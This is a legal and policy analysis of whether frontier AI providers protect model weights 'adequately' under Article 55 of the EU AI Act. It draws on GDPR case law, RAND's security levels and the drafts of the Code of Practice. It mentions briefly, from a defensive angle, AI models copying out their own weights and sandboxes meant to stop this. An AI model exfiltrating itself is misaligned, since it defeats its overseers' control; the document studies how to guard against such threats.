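- **The state of science and technology** includes the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not anyone can yet put it into practice.

A security measure usually moves down these tiers as it ages. It starts in research, joins the state of the art when a product reaches the market, becomes an accepted rule as its use spreads, and then becomes obsolete. The boundaries are blurred, and Schmitz concedes that courts may have to take part in disputes among technicians to decide which tier a measure belongs to.

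The tiers fit RAND's benchmarks fairly well. Much of SL1 and SL2 seems to fall under the generally accepted rules. The specialised devices that RAND recommended developing for SL5 belonged to the most advanced tier at the time. Confidential computing was not yet ready for everyday use in 2024 and fell somewhere between research and the state of the art.

Recital 115 offers slight evidence of which tier applies. It lists "adequate technical and established solutions" among the things that could help a provider. "Established" suggests methods with a track record, which would put the standard closer to accepted rules than to research. But the phrase appears in a list of examples, and established methods may be too weak for a model that intelligence services want to steal.

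If the state of the art limits Article 55 as it limits the GDPR, providers do not have to install protections that do not yet exist. If it does not, a model could be so dangerous that no available protection would be adequate, and its provider could not lawfully put it on the market. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reaches a similar conclusion about high-risk systems from Article 9, which requires their providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. If even state-of-the-art measures cannot achieve that, he argues, the company should not deploy the system. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such requirement, and reading a ban into the word "adequate" would be bold. An official who wanted a ban would have a stronger legal basis in Article 55(1)(b), which separately requires providers to mitigate systemic risks.

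Legislators have been more precise in environmental law. The EU's directive on industrial emissions requires "best available techniques" and defines each word. A technique is available if it has been developed on a scale that allows an industry to use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering its costs and advantages. There is no comparable definition for protecting model weights.

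Someone still has to decide what the state of the art is. Porcedda notes that the GDPR has no catalogue of measures that meet it, and that the answer depends on technical standards which large technology companies help to write. Schmitz similarly worries that industry associations tend to seek approval for what they already consider best practice. This worry is greater for frontier AI, where so few companies do the work that their common practice could easily pass for the standard, even if all of them protected their weights poorly. The *Kalkar* tiers help because they tie the state of the art to the best methods available, not to what most companies do.

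### How the Court reviews security measures

The *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* case began in July 2019, when the media revealed that hackers had published personal data from the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency, affecting more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued. One woman claimed 1,000 leva, about €510, for her fear that someone would misuse her data or even blackmail or kidnap her. The Bulgarian courts had to decide whether the agency's security had been "appropriate" under Article 32 of the GDPR, and the country's supreme administrative court asked the Court of Justice how to assess this. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024) describes the Court's ruling as the first judgment to deal specifically with the GDPR's security requirements.

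The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk, not eliminating it. It also requires organisations to be able to show that their measures comply, which would be pointless if every breach proved those measures inadequate. However, an attack by outsiders does not automatically excuse the organisation. If its own failure to meet its security duties made the attack possible, it can be liable unless it proves that this failure did not cause the damage.

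The Court then described a two-stage review. A judge first identifies the risks, their likelihood and their possible consequences, then asks whether the measures suit those risks, given the state of the art, the costs and the nature of the processing. The organisation has some discretion in choosing measures, but the judge must examine their substance. This includes how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice, so a well-written security policy is not enough if nobody followed it.

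The burden of proof falls on the organisation. The Court reasoned that people's data is only as safe as the measures protecting it, so organisations should have an incentive to do "everything in their power". The Court also said that national law cannot require an expert's report in every case, and that a judge cannot treat such a report as conclusive. A recent review by an independent public authority may make a report unnecessary.

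A month later, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same approach to a much smaller mistake in *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (The Weekly Law Reports, 2024). A customer had bought an appliance, and the paperwork contained his address, income and bank details. Staff mistakenly gave both the appliance and the paperwork to another customer who had jumped the queue, but recovered them within half an hour. The Court held that an employee's error can indicate poor security, since it may result from negligence or bad organisation, but does not prove it. The judge must consider all the evidence the company offers.

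A Danish criminal case shows how concrete this review can be. Littler's *Missing security measures triggered GDPR fine* (2026) describes two charges against the Region of Southern Denmark. The first concerned a database whose users could, for more than 18 months, see information about some 23,000 other people, including children in psychiatric care, by changing the web address. The Western High Court convicted the region on this charge and fined it 500,000 kroner (about €67,000), partly because a breach reported in 2018 had involved the same type of flaw. The second charge concerned a presentation from 2011 with personal identification numbers hidden behind a chart. The court acquitted the region of this charge because the region had taken organisational measures and no technical tool at the time could effectively find such data.

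These rulings are a good but imperfect guide to Article 55. The principle that applies most easily is that a breach alone does not prove that security was inadequate. It follows from the idea that security law is about managing risk, which "adequate" expresses as well as "appropriate" does. A provider could use this defence if it lost its weights through an unknown flaw in someone else's software. Its defence would be much weaker if it had already seen the flaw that led to the loss, as the Danish region had.

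The Court's rule on the burden of proof is harder to apply to the AI Act. The Court based it on GDPR articles that make organisations responsible for demonstrating compliance, and it was ruling on a claim for damages. In *BL v MediaMarktSaturn* it distinguished damages, which compensate, from fines, which punish. The AI Office would be seeking a fine, and an authority seeking to punish a company ordinarily has to prove the infringement. But Article 55(2) also refers to providers demonstrating compliance, so officials can reasonably expect the company to produce its evidence first, and a company with none would be in a poor position whoever bears the burden of proof.

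Porcedda fears that leaving national courts to judge security case by case will split the GDPR into different national versions, and she would prefer coordination at EU level. This objection to the Court's approach has less force for AI models because Article 55 already has a single supervisor. That raises a different problem, which Riccio (2024) identifies in the GDPR, where undefined formulas are flexible but leave the supervisor with ample discretion. The AI Office has so few companies to supervise that it could shape the meaning of "adequate" through private correspondence long before a court considers the term.

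### Effort or result

Lawyers, especially in the French tradition, distinguish a duty of effort from a duty of result. A doctor has a duty of effort, which means treating the patient with proper care but not promising a cure. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel has a duty of result and breaches it if the parcel never arrives, however hard the courier tried.

Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider to ensure an adequate level of protection, which is not the same as ensuring that nobody ever steals the weights. The verb "ensure" gives some support to a stricter reading, under which every theft would be an infringement. The GDPR requires organisations to implement measures that ensure a level of security, whereas Article 55 requires the provider to ensure the level directly. But the word "adequate" would be out of place if the drafters had wanted a guarantee. The Court's reasoning on the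 GDPR also weighs heavily against the stricter reading, and nobody could honestly guarantee protection against the strongest states.

A pure duty of effort does not fit either. A provider might spend heavily on security products but configure them badly and leave a copy of the weights on an unprotected server. Despite that effort, its model would not have an adequate level of protection. The provider would fall short even under the GDPR, because the Court insists on considering the practical effects of security measures.

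The most convincing reading combines the two. The provider must actually reach a certain level of protection, and falling short breaks the law even if the provider meant well and nothing is stolen. If it has reached that level, a successful theft does not put it in breach. The required level depends on risk and circumstances, so a duty that would otherwise be modest can become very demanding for a dangerous model.

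If Article 55 requires a level of protection, a provider that completes a checklist such as RAND's benchmarks has evidence that it has met its duty, but officials may still check whether its actual protection is adequate.

### What a yardstick must supply

To decide whether a company's security is "adequate", an official or judge needs a standard that specifies the threat, how well the company must resist it, the date of assessment and how to prove that the standard is met.

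The threat comes first because protection is always against something. Recital 115 lists events such as theft and leakage, but not who might cause them. The first stage of the Court's review requires the likelihood and severity of these events, which cannot be estimated without some idea of who might attack and with what resources. A locked server room protects well against a burglar but poorly against an administrator with a key. The accidental leaks in the recital need separate treatment because they have no attacker.

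If the law tolerates some successful attacks, the yardstick also needs a threshold for how much resistance is enough. "Likely to stop" an attacker could mean a 60% or a 95% chance, over one attempt or a year of attempts. The Court has not set a figure and probably never will, because it weighs all the circumstances. An official doesn't need an exact figure but does need some idea of how often protection can fail and still be adequate.

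The date matters because both attacks and defences improve. The Danish court acquitted the region on the second charge because of the tools available at the time. Similarly, a judge should not fault a provider for missing a method invented after the theft. But a provider cannot rely indefinitely on an assessment from the day of release. The GDPR requires organisations to review and update their measures, and Recital 115 extends protection over the model's whole lifecycle where appropriate.

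Proof is likely to be the hardest element. A clean record is weak evidence, because a company may never have faced a serious attack. The Court's rulings favour evidence of how measures work in practice. Under those rulings, recent independent reviews carry some weight, but no expert's report is conclusive. A company can hire testers to imitate an attack by ordinary criminals and present the results as evidence. Testers cannot imitate an OC5 operation, so a standard based on such an attacker must also specify what other evidence would count.

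## How the Code of Practice treats the security levels

Two drafts of the Code of Practice would have required signatories to meet SL3. The final text of July 2025 does not name a security level, but it requires protection against an outside attacker almost identical to the one in RAND's OC3.

### SL3 in the drafts

The AI Office selected independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups and write the Code. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group responsible for technical measures, including security. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including member state representatives, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

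The Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). A single measure, "Measure 12", covered both safety measures, which control what a model does, and security measures, which keep people from stealing it. Some readers asked for more concrete commitments, so the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), published five weeks later, specified "a level of security mitigations that we believe to be appropriate", which suggests that the first draft had not set one. The drafters said they expected feedback on their choice.

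Commitment 12 of the Code's second draft required security measures that would thwart "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats", in line with RAND's SL3 benchmark, the list of measures for that level. RAND had said that its benchmarks were not a compliance regime, but the draft came close to using the SL3 benchmark as one. It listed its own measures that every signatory's protection "will include", and it proposed a target of applying them to 100% of the copies of unreleased weights. A signatory could therefore have fallen short by omitting a listed measure, even if its security kept out every criminal group.

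The same draft argued against fixed lists of safety measures because they might become outdated or even counterproductive. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) extended this argument to security. It required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and turned the lists of security measures into illustrative examples. The drafters said they made this change in response to comments about how prescriptive the measures were. It moved the requirement from RAND's benchmark for SL3 to something much closer to RAND's definition of that level.

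The third draft, published in March, was stricter about state attackers. The December draft had only encouraged signatories to pursue SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal their weights. The third draft required signatories to research and implement measures in line with at least SL4 "or equivalent" if they could reasonably foresee attackers at OC4. OC4 operations are routine for the strongest states, so a leading AI company would have struggled to argue that it could not foresee any. In effect, the third draft probably required such companies to work towards SL4.

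It is hard to tell what companies, civil society groups or security experts thought of SL3. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, but their notes on the security commitments summarise the comments without attributing them. The summaries include requests for concreteness and proportionate application, and complaints about prescriptive measures, but no comment that SL3 itself was too demanding or too weak.

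Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, published on 10 July 2025, replaced the reference to SL3 with a goal that each signatory defines for itself. Unlike the drafts, the chapter has no notes on what changed and why, so any explanation for dropping SL3 is a guess. Companies may have objected to SL3 itself or to the conditional duty to pursue SL4. The drafters may also have been reluctant to tie an EU document to a scale that RAND, a private American organisation, can revise whenever it likes. The second explanation fits better with their decision to copy RAND's description of the attacker into the Code's glossary.

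| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level for all signatories | SL3 benchmark | At least the SL3 security goal "or equivalent" | None by name |
| State attackers | Encouragement to pursue SL4 or above | Duty to pursue at least SL4 if OC4 attackers are reasonably foreseeable | Part of the signatory's goal if it expects them |
| Status of the listed measures | Compulsory | Illustrative | Compulsory unless an alternative achieves the same objective |
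| Outside technical standards | Measures must be in line with them | Measures must accord with them | Signatories report how far their measures align with them |

The final chapter of the Code no longer names a security level, but its list of measures is more binding than the third draft's, so not every revision loosened the Code.

### Commitment 6 and the Security Goal

In Commitment 6 of the final chapter, signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", a phrase from the AI Act, for their models and the models' physical infrastructure. The corresponding commitments in the second and third drafts did not use the word "adequate".

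The commitment also states that this protection should ensure that the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft are "acceptable". Under the Code, then, a model has adequate protection when the remaining risk is acceptable. This is some progress because it ties security to public harm. But "acceptable" also needs a definition, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk to accept. They must at least set their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release.

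Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect a model throughout its lifecycle, including development before release, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. It is not entirely clear whether the AI Act's security duty covers a finished model awaiting launch, but signatories have promised to protect such a model unless a more capable one is already free to download.

The second and third drafts also covered "associated assets", including unreleased algorithmic insights, but the final Commitment 6 mentions only models and their infrastructure. RAND's newer scale for protecting know-how therefore has no obvious place in the Code.

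Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which specifies the threat actors its security measures "are intended to protect against". The goal must take account of the model's current and expected capabilities. Considering expected capabilities makes sense because some security measures can take up to a year to put in place, as the drafters had noted in March. The goal must also cover non-state external threats, insider threats and other expected threat actors.

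The chapter's glossary defines **non-state external threats** as hostile operations by non-state actors roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. These attackers have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the target. RAND describes the outside attackers in OC3 in the same terms, except that their budget is in dollars.

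The Code defines **insider threats** broadly but gives no figures for them. The glossary mentions senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy themselves out. It also counts accidental leakage, which is covered by Recital 115 of the AI Act but not by RAND's scale.

The third draft treated insiders as one kind of "non-state-level" adversary, but the definition in the final glossary does not limit them to people acting for themselves or for private rivals. Read literally, it could include an industrial spy placed on the staff by a foreign government. That would go beyond SL3, since planting trained agents is mainly a method of OC4 and OC5 attackers. The drafters may not have intended this, and a signatory could reasonably reply that the other examples suggest ordinary insiders.

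The Code does not define **other expected threat actors**. The category would normally include a state intelligence service or a criminal group with much more than €1 million to spend. If a signatory expects such an attacker, Measure 6.1 requires it to include that attacker in its security goal. This keeps the conditional duty from the third draft, but in vaguer terms.

This gives companies an incentive to understate the attackers they expect. A company that says it expects attacks by a foreign intelligence service takes on a security goal it may be unable to meet, while one that says it expects only criminals has a much easier task. The third draft guarded against this by asking what signatories could "reasonably foresee", but the final text says only "expected". Still, a recital in the chapter calls for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. A signatory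 that ignored an obvious attacker would find it hard to reconcile its security goal with that aim.

### Measure 6.2 and alternative measures

Under Measure 6.2, signatories implement "appropriate" security measures to meet their Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the chapter. Each entry pairs an objective with one or more measures. For example, one objective is to prevent unauthorised copying of weights to devices the company does not manage. The listed measure is access management on every device that stores weights, with alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device.

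A signatory may depart from a listed measure, for instance because its systems work differently, but it must then use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify that alternative to the AI Office. This is a compromise between the compulsory lists in the December draft and the illustrative ones in the March draft, and it suits a field where the best tools change quickly.

The freedom the rule gives companies depends on how each objective is worded. No company can completely achieve the "prevention of unauthorised network access". But almost any measure achieves some "reduction of the risk of social engineering", so a company could replace the listed measure, email filtering, with an annual reminder to staff and claim that the risk had fallen slightly.

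The Security Goal limits such substitutions, because the measures as a whole must still meet it. For the same reason, a signatory that implemented every measure in the appendix but could not keep out a ten-person criminal team would not have complied with Measure 6.2. The Code therefore keeps RAND's distinction between a level and its benchmark, although it uses neither term.

The third draft of the Code required "state-of-the-art" security measures, but the final version uses the less demanding word "appropriate". Its glossary defines a measure as appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it reflects best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what providers of systemic-risk models accept as best. On its face, this allows a small group of companies to set the standard by agreeing on it, which is the danger Schmitz saw in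 industry associations.

However, signatories recognise in a recital that appropriate measures will "often" have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. That exception is narrow, since hardly any security measure rules out a risk conclusively. The glossary defines the state of the art more ambitiously than Schmitz does, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". This definition is closer to the highest of the *Kalkar* tiers than to the middle one, so meeting the state of the art may take more under the Code than under the GDPR.

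### Appendix 4 compared with the SL3 benchmark

Appendix 4 closely resembles the second draft's lists, which the drafters had tied to SL3. The table compares the appendix with the main measures in RAND's benchmark, including those carried over from SL1 and SL2. The last two rows show measures that RAND introduces only at SL4.

| RAND's measure | RAND level | Appendix 4 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
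| Encryption of the weights | SL1, stronger at SL2 | At least 256-bit encryption in storage and transport, "as appropriate", with keys in a dedicated security chip | Match |
| Access for relevant staff only | SL1 | Explicit authorisation of people and software, with checks at least every six months | Match |
| A record of who opened the weights | SL1 | A registry of every place that stores weights, and alerts on copying to unmanaged devices | Partial: covers copies, not every opening |
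| Multifactor login | SL1, with physical security keys at SL2 | Multifactor login of any kind | Partial |
| Prompt software updates | SL1, with deadlines at SL2 | Regular updates | Partial: no deadlines |
| Storage on servers only | SL2 | Alerts on copying to unmanaged devices | Partial: no ban on laptops |
| External security reviews | SL2 | Regular reviews if internal expertise is inadequate | Weaker |
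| Rewards for reporting flaws | SL2 | Bug bounties, "as appropriate" | Match, with a qualification |
| Funds for responding to incidents | SL2 | A security team that handles incidents | Similar |
| Checks on suppliers | SL2 | None | Missing |
| Central storage on dedicated devices | SL3 | None | Missing |
| Access through software that hinders copying | SL3 | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output | Match |
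| Insider threat programme | SL3 | Background checks and staff training | Match in substance |
| Simulated attacks by an elite outside team | SL3 | Frequent simulated attacks, with no rule on who carries them out | Weaker |
| Decoys | SL3 | None | Missing |
| Searches for intruders and hidden devices | SL3 | Intrusion detection and regular site inspections | Match |
| Two independent layers of security | SL3 | None | Missing |
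| Confidential computing | SL4 | Yes, "as appropriate" | Goes beyond SL3 |
| Integrity tests for employees | SL4 | Yes, periodically | Goes beyond SL3 |

The most serious gap is that the appendix does not require two independent layers of defence. A signatory can implement everything in it and still depend on a single set of defences, so one bad flaw might expose the weights. The appendix does include "zero trust architecture", in which systems verify every access request, even from inside the company's own network. This limits how far an intruder can get, but it does not ensure that a separate set of defences holds if the first fails.

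The second draft required signatories to keep weights on dedicated devices that hosted only equally sensitive material. The third draft gave dedicated storage as an example, and the final appendix omits it without explanation. The omission makes it easier for an attacker to reach the weights through a less important program on the same machine.

The missing supplier checks matter because RAND lists attacks through suppliers as a separate category of attack vector. Appendix 4 requires background checks on contractors who could gain access to the weights. These checks do not cover the hardware and software that the company buys, so an attacker could tamper with a component before delivery without having to pass one.

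For an official, the most important gap may be external review. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, companies routinely bring in outside reviewers. The Code's second draft required frequent reviews by an accredited third party, but Appendix 4 requires outside review only if the company judges its own expertise inadequate. A signatory that relies on its own staff may therefore have no independent evidence to offer if someone challenges its security, and the Court's case law suggests that such evidence would carry weight.

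The appendix goes further than SL3 on confidential computing and integrity tests for employees. The drafters first included confidential computing in the second draft, in December, which required signatories to use it "once available and practical". They changed this to "if feasible" in March and "as appropriate" in July. The final wording no longer refers to whether the technology is ready, which RAND's experts had questioned in 2024, so a signatory that declines to use it now has to explain why it is unsuitable or unnecessary. Integrity tests, an SL4 measure, were not in the security lists of the December or March drafts. The drafters added them in July, when they also removed the name SL3.

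The appendix also calls for checking training data for signs of tampering and for using sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop a model from reaching other systems and copying out its own weights. RAND's five classes describe operations by people, so they do not measure how well a model could steal weights.

Overall, Appendix 4 is somewhat weaker than the SL3 benchmark. A signatory that implements only the appendix would have most of the access controls and monitoring that RAND expects at SL3, but less defence in depth and less outside scrutiny. The signatory could still be at SL3, because RAND accepts that a company can reach a level with a different set of measures, but implementing the appendix is not enough to show it.

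### Is SL3 still the minimum?

Measure 6.1 names criminals and insiders, the same two kinds of attacker as SL3. One reading is that SL3 is still the minimum in effect. The opposing view is that the Code sets no minimum, because it lets each signatory write its own goal and never mentions a level.

The Code's glossary specifies the number, skill, time, money and infrastructure of outside attackers, so a signatory cannot promise to stop "cybercriminals" and then assume they are weak. A recital applies the glossary's definitions throughout the chapter, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. A Security Goal that left out the glossary's ten-person criminal team would therefore not satisfy Measure 6.1.

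The drafting history gives only weak support to the view that the Code sets no minimum. The drafters deleted a sentence that required at least SL3, and lawyers often infer from a deletion that the drafters no longer wanted the rule. But when they removed it, they also added definitions of non-state external threats and insider threats, which were both missing from the third draft's glossary of 33 terms. They seem to have replaced a reference to RAND's attacker with a description of that attacker.

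The no-minimum view is more persuasive about how often the defences must succeed. RAND's SL3 describes a system that "can likely thwart" the attackers in OC3, whereas a Security Goal only names the attackers whom the measures are "intended" to protect against. If a signatory's defences would stop the ten-person team in four attempts out of ten, it would be hard to call them SL3, since "likely" presumably means more than half. But the wording of Measure 6.1 alone would not show that the signatory had failed, because the signatory did intend to stop the team.

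The rest of Commitment 6 partly fills this gap by requiring that the measures be appropriate for meeting the goal and that the protection as a whole keep systemic risk acceptable. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, a 60% chance of losing it to criminals could hardly be acceptable. Even a 20% chance might be too high, although a system with that chance of failure could plausibly qualify for SL3. For a much less dangerous model, the signatory could argue that protection that succeeds less often is enough. The Code's standard can therefore be stricter or looser than "likely", depending on the model.

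The vague treatment of insiders also weakens the case for an SL3 minimum. Every signatory must name insider threats, but the glossary does not specify how skilled or well placed the insiders might be, and RAND is not precise about them either. The Code is clearer than RAND's definition of SL3 in one respect, because it lists external and insider threats separately and requires signatories to name both.

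On balance, the final Code sets a minimum drawn from SL3. It defines the outside attacker in almost the same terms as OC3 and requires some protection against insiders, but it does not specify the success rate that would make these a security level. A signatory breaches Measure 6.1 if it says it aims to stop only amateurs or opportunists (OC1 and OC2). If it names the right attackers but defends poorly against them, it complies with Measure 6.1, and the AI Office would have to rely on Measure 6.2 and the test of acceptable risk instead.

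Like RAND's levels, this minimum will become harder to meet as attackers' tools improve, because the Code of Practice defines the attacker by number of people, time and money, not by specific techniques.

### What signatories report and publish

The only mention of RAND in the final chapter is in Measure 7.3(3), which deals with the Model Report. This is the document in which a signatory explains to the AI Office how it has assessed and reduced a model's risks. On security, the report must contain:

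- the Security Goal
- all the security measures in place
- an account of how those measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report"
- a justification for any alternative to the measures listed in Appendix 4.

The Code refers to RAND's recommendations as part of a reporting duty and does not require signatories to follow them. A signatory could instead compare its measures with an international standard, or report that they match RAND's recommendations only in part. The reference still gives RAND's scale an official use. A signatory could state that it meets the SL3 benchmark except for three measures and explain the exceptions, which would give the AI Office a common reference for comparing companies. This is close to how RAND intended its benchmarks to be used.

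The AI Office should normally receive the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the report up to 15 business days later and send an interim version first. The interim version has to explain why the risks are acceptable but does not have to contain the Security Goal, so the AI Office could first see the goal about three weeks after release. For a company's most capable models, the signatory updates the report, including its account of security, at least every six months, with some exceptions.

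The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove details that would help an attacker or reveal commercial secrets. The summary of a Model Report includes a high-level description of the security measures, but the Code does not require it to state the Security Goal. CSET criticises this limited disclosure because it reduces outside scrutiny. Companies have good reason to keep particular defences secret, but less reason to keep the Security Goal secret, because an attacker would learn little from knowing which kinds of attackers a company aims to stop.

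Public frameworks therefore don't show everything that signatories have promised the AI Office. The *International AI Safety Report* found public commitments to protect weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, the two kinds of attacker that every Security Goal must include. A signatory that has made no such public commitment would still have to name both kinds in its Model Report, which only officials can read.

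Companies' general reactions to the Code show little about what they think of its security requirements. According to CSET, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support in July 2025, while Meta said it would not sign. A provider that does not sign does not need a Security Goal, but it must still meet the duty in Article 55. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour officials will want from these providers too. If so, they may still have to explain how they would stop an attack by ten professionals with €1 million and several months.

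## Can a security level decide whether protection is adequate?

The Code of Practice gives RAND's levels a place in a provider's report to the AI Office, but it does not make any level the test of adequacy. Someone who wanted to do that would need an argument like this one:

1. Whether protection is adequate depends on the attackers a provider should expect.
2. The security levels rank those attackers.
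3. The measures for a level do stop that level's attackers.
4. An authority can check whether a company has reached a level.
5. Therefore, once the authority knows which level a model requires, it can decide whether the model's protection is adequate.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish which level is adequate. RAND doesn't choose one either, and its report concludes that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". A company can use the scale to estimate that its defences would probably stop a criminal gang, but it can't use the scale to decide whether that is enough. The premises also have problems.

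### Adequacy depends on more than attackers

Suppose a provider expects the same criminal gang to try to steal two models. One is unusually good at writing advertisements, and the other can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The second theft would do far more harm, so a 10% chance of losing the first model might be tolerable when the same chance of losing the second is not. A ranking of attackers leaves out this difference in harm to the public, which counts under Article 55.

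An official who looks only at the expected attacker can also demand too much protection. A foreign government might badly want a model for commercial reasons even if the model can do little harm. The official would then require expensive protection against intelligence services, although the theft would mainly hurt the provider's shareholders.

Security levels are based on attackers' capabilities, but the accidental leaks in Recital 115 involve no attacker. A company at SL3 probably has fewer such leaks than a company at SL1, because it keeps the weights in one place and lets fewer people reach them. But this is a side effect of measures meant to stop attackers, and RAND's experts did not estimate how often accidents happen at each level.

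Another gap concerns models that copy out their own weights, which the Code counts as an insider threat. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked threat modelling for AI systems that attack their own host infrastructure fifth among the field's most cost-effective projects. They favoured important problems that few people were already working on, so an official can't expect to find a finished threat model.

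The first premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. Adequacy depends partly on which attackers can be expected, and a security level can help with that part.

### Ranking different attackers on one scale

The second premise is true by definition, because RAND stipulates that each class of operation can do everything the classes below it can. This ranks the classes but doesn't guarantee that every real attacker fits into a single class. Someone with $5,000, modest skills and an administrator's password belongs in OC2 by budget and OC3 by access. The people who got into Claude Mythos with a contractor's login had roughly this profile.

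RAND advises readers to find the class that "best fits" the operation that worries them and to adjust their defences where the real threat differs. This is sensible advice for a security team, which loses nothing by adjusting. In a legal dispute, though, the provider and the AI Office would have opposing interests in which class is chosen.

The ranking is still useful for judging protection against most outside attackers. An operation with 1,000 people and several years is harder to stop than one with ten people and several months, so a provider that can't stop the smaller operation can't credibly claim to stop the larger one. The ranking is least useful for attackers who are strong in one respect and weak in the others, such as insiders.

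### Do the measures stop the attackers?

RAND writes that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are meant to inform security teams' decisions, and RAND expects they will need correcting over time. It calls the levels and benchmarks a rough tool for relating the measures a company takes to the results it can expect.

An authority can still use the levels despite these disclaimers, since RAND has no say in how EU law treats its work. But the disclaimers limit how much the levels can prove. A provider accused of missing a measure could quote RAND to show that the list was never meant as a set of legal requirements, and the AI Office could quote the same sentence to a provider that claims its completed checklist proves its protection is adequate.

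Past breaches are also a reason for caution. RAND lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. The breach at LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix became available. Attackers also put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company.

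These cases show that attackers can breach a strong organisation through one neglected device. RAND doesn't say which level any of the victims had reached, so the cases don't show that the SL3 or SL4 measures fail. A completed benchmark would be good evidence of adequate protection only if someone had checked that the measures covered everything they were supposed to cover.

A better test would compare the number of breaches at companies with different security levels. *AI Security Priorities* recommends research on whether security assessments identify real weaknesses, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. The first two questions seem answerable within a few years. The third will be very hard to answer for frontier AI because there are only about a dozen companies and no publicly confirmed thefts of weights. For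 now, the premise that a benchmark stops the attackers it is designed to stop rests on expert judgement. That is reassuring for SL1 and SL2, where the experts agreed, but much less so for SL4 and SL5.

### The effect of repeated attempts

Suppose that a system stops 95% of the operations in a given class, which seems comfortably enough for a level that requires it to "likely thwart" them. If ten operations target the system and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

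The table gives the chance of at least one theft for other success rates. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured these rates for an AI company.

| Chance of stopping each operation | Theft after one operation | Theft after ten | Theft after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
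| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the risk at 5% over ten operations, a system would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each one. The word "likely" in SL3's definition fits every row of the table.

Assuming independence probably makes the figures too high in some cases. All ten operations face the same defences, so if the first group fails because the system has no flaw it could use, the next group may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that the system has a flaw every attacker would find and a 95% chance that it has none. The risk then stays at 5% however many groups try. But attackers can also learn from their own or other people's failed attempts, which raises the risk, while defenders who notice the attempts can learn from them and reduce it.

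The number of attempts is also uncertain. The strongest states run many OC4 operations, but they have many targets besides AI companies. A provider of a famous model might face several such operations a year or none, and might not detect them.

RAND's scores for single operations are a reasonable way to compare methods of attack. But adequacy concerns a model's whole period of use, and a theft does as much harm on the tenth attempt as on the first. An official who wants to judge adequacy by a security level therefore has to add a period of time and an estimate of how many operations to expect in it, since the level's definition includes neither.

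### AI-assisted attackers and scores from 2024

AI tools may make small groups much more dangerous. These groups would stay in the same attacker class, though people sometimes describe them as "moving up" the scale, and the protection needed against that class would rise.

The benchmarks would also have to change. A score above 1 calls for protection, so raising the OC2 score for one method from 1 to 2 would move protection against that method from the SL3 list to the SL2 list. A company that had completed the old SL2 list would then lack a measure on the new one.

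The Code's description of outside attackers is also ambiguous. It refers to operations "roughly comparable" to ten experienced professionals working for several months. One person with many capable AI agents might be comparable to such a team in what they can achieve, but not in headcount or cost. Comparing what attackers can achieve makes more sense, because a provider's defences have to withstand the attack however many people are behind it and whatever it cost. On that reading, many more people would belong to the group every signatory has promised to guard against.

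There is reasonable evidence that attackers already benefit from AI. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to security analyses by AI companies, criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their cyber operations. These companies can see how customers misuse their own products but know less about how open-weight models are used, so their analyses probably miss some misuse. *AI Security Priorities* adds that AI speeds up the search for software flaws, makes it possible to deceive many people at once, and leaves defenders less time to respond.

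The same agenda shows how much AI systems have improved at programming since RAND's experts settled their scores. In early 2024, they solved fewer than 14% of a set of real-world programming tasks. By late 2025, the best models solved more than 75%. Programming and hacking are different skills, but they overlap a lot because an attacker has to read unfamiliar code and find the mistakes in it.

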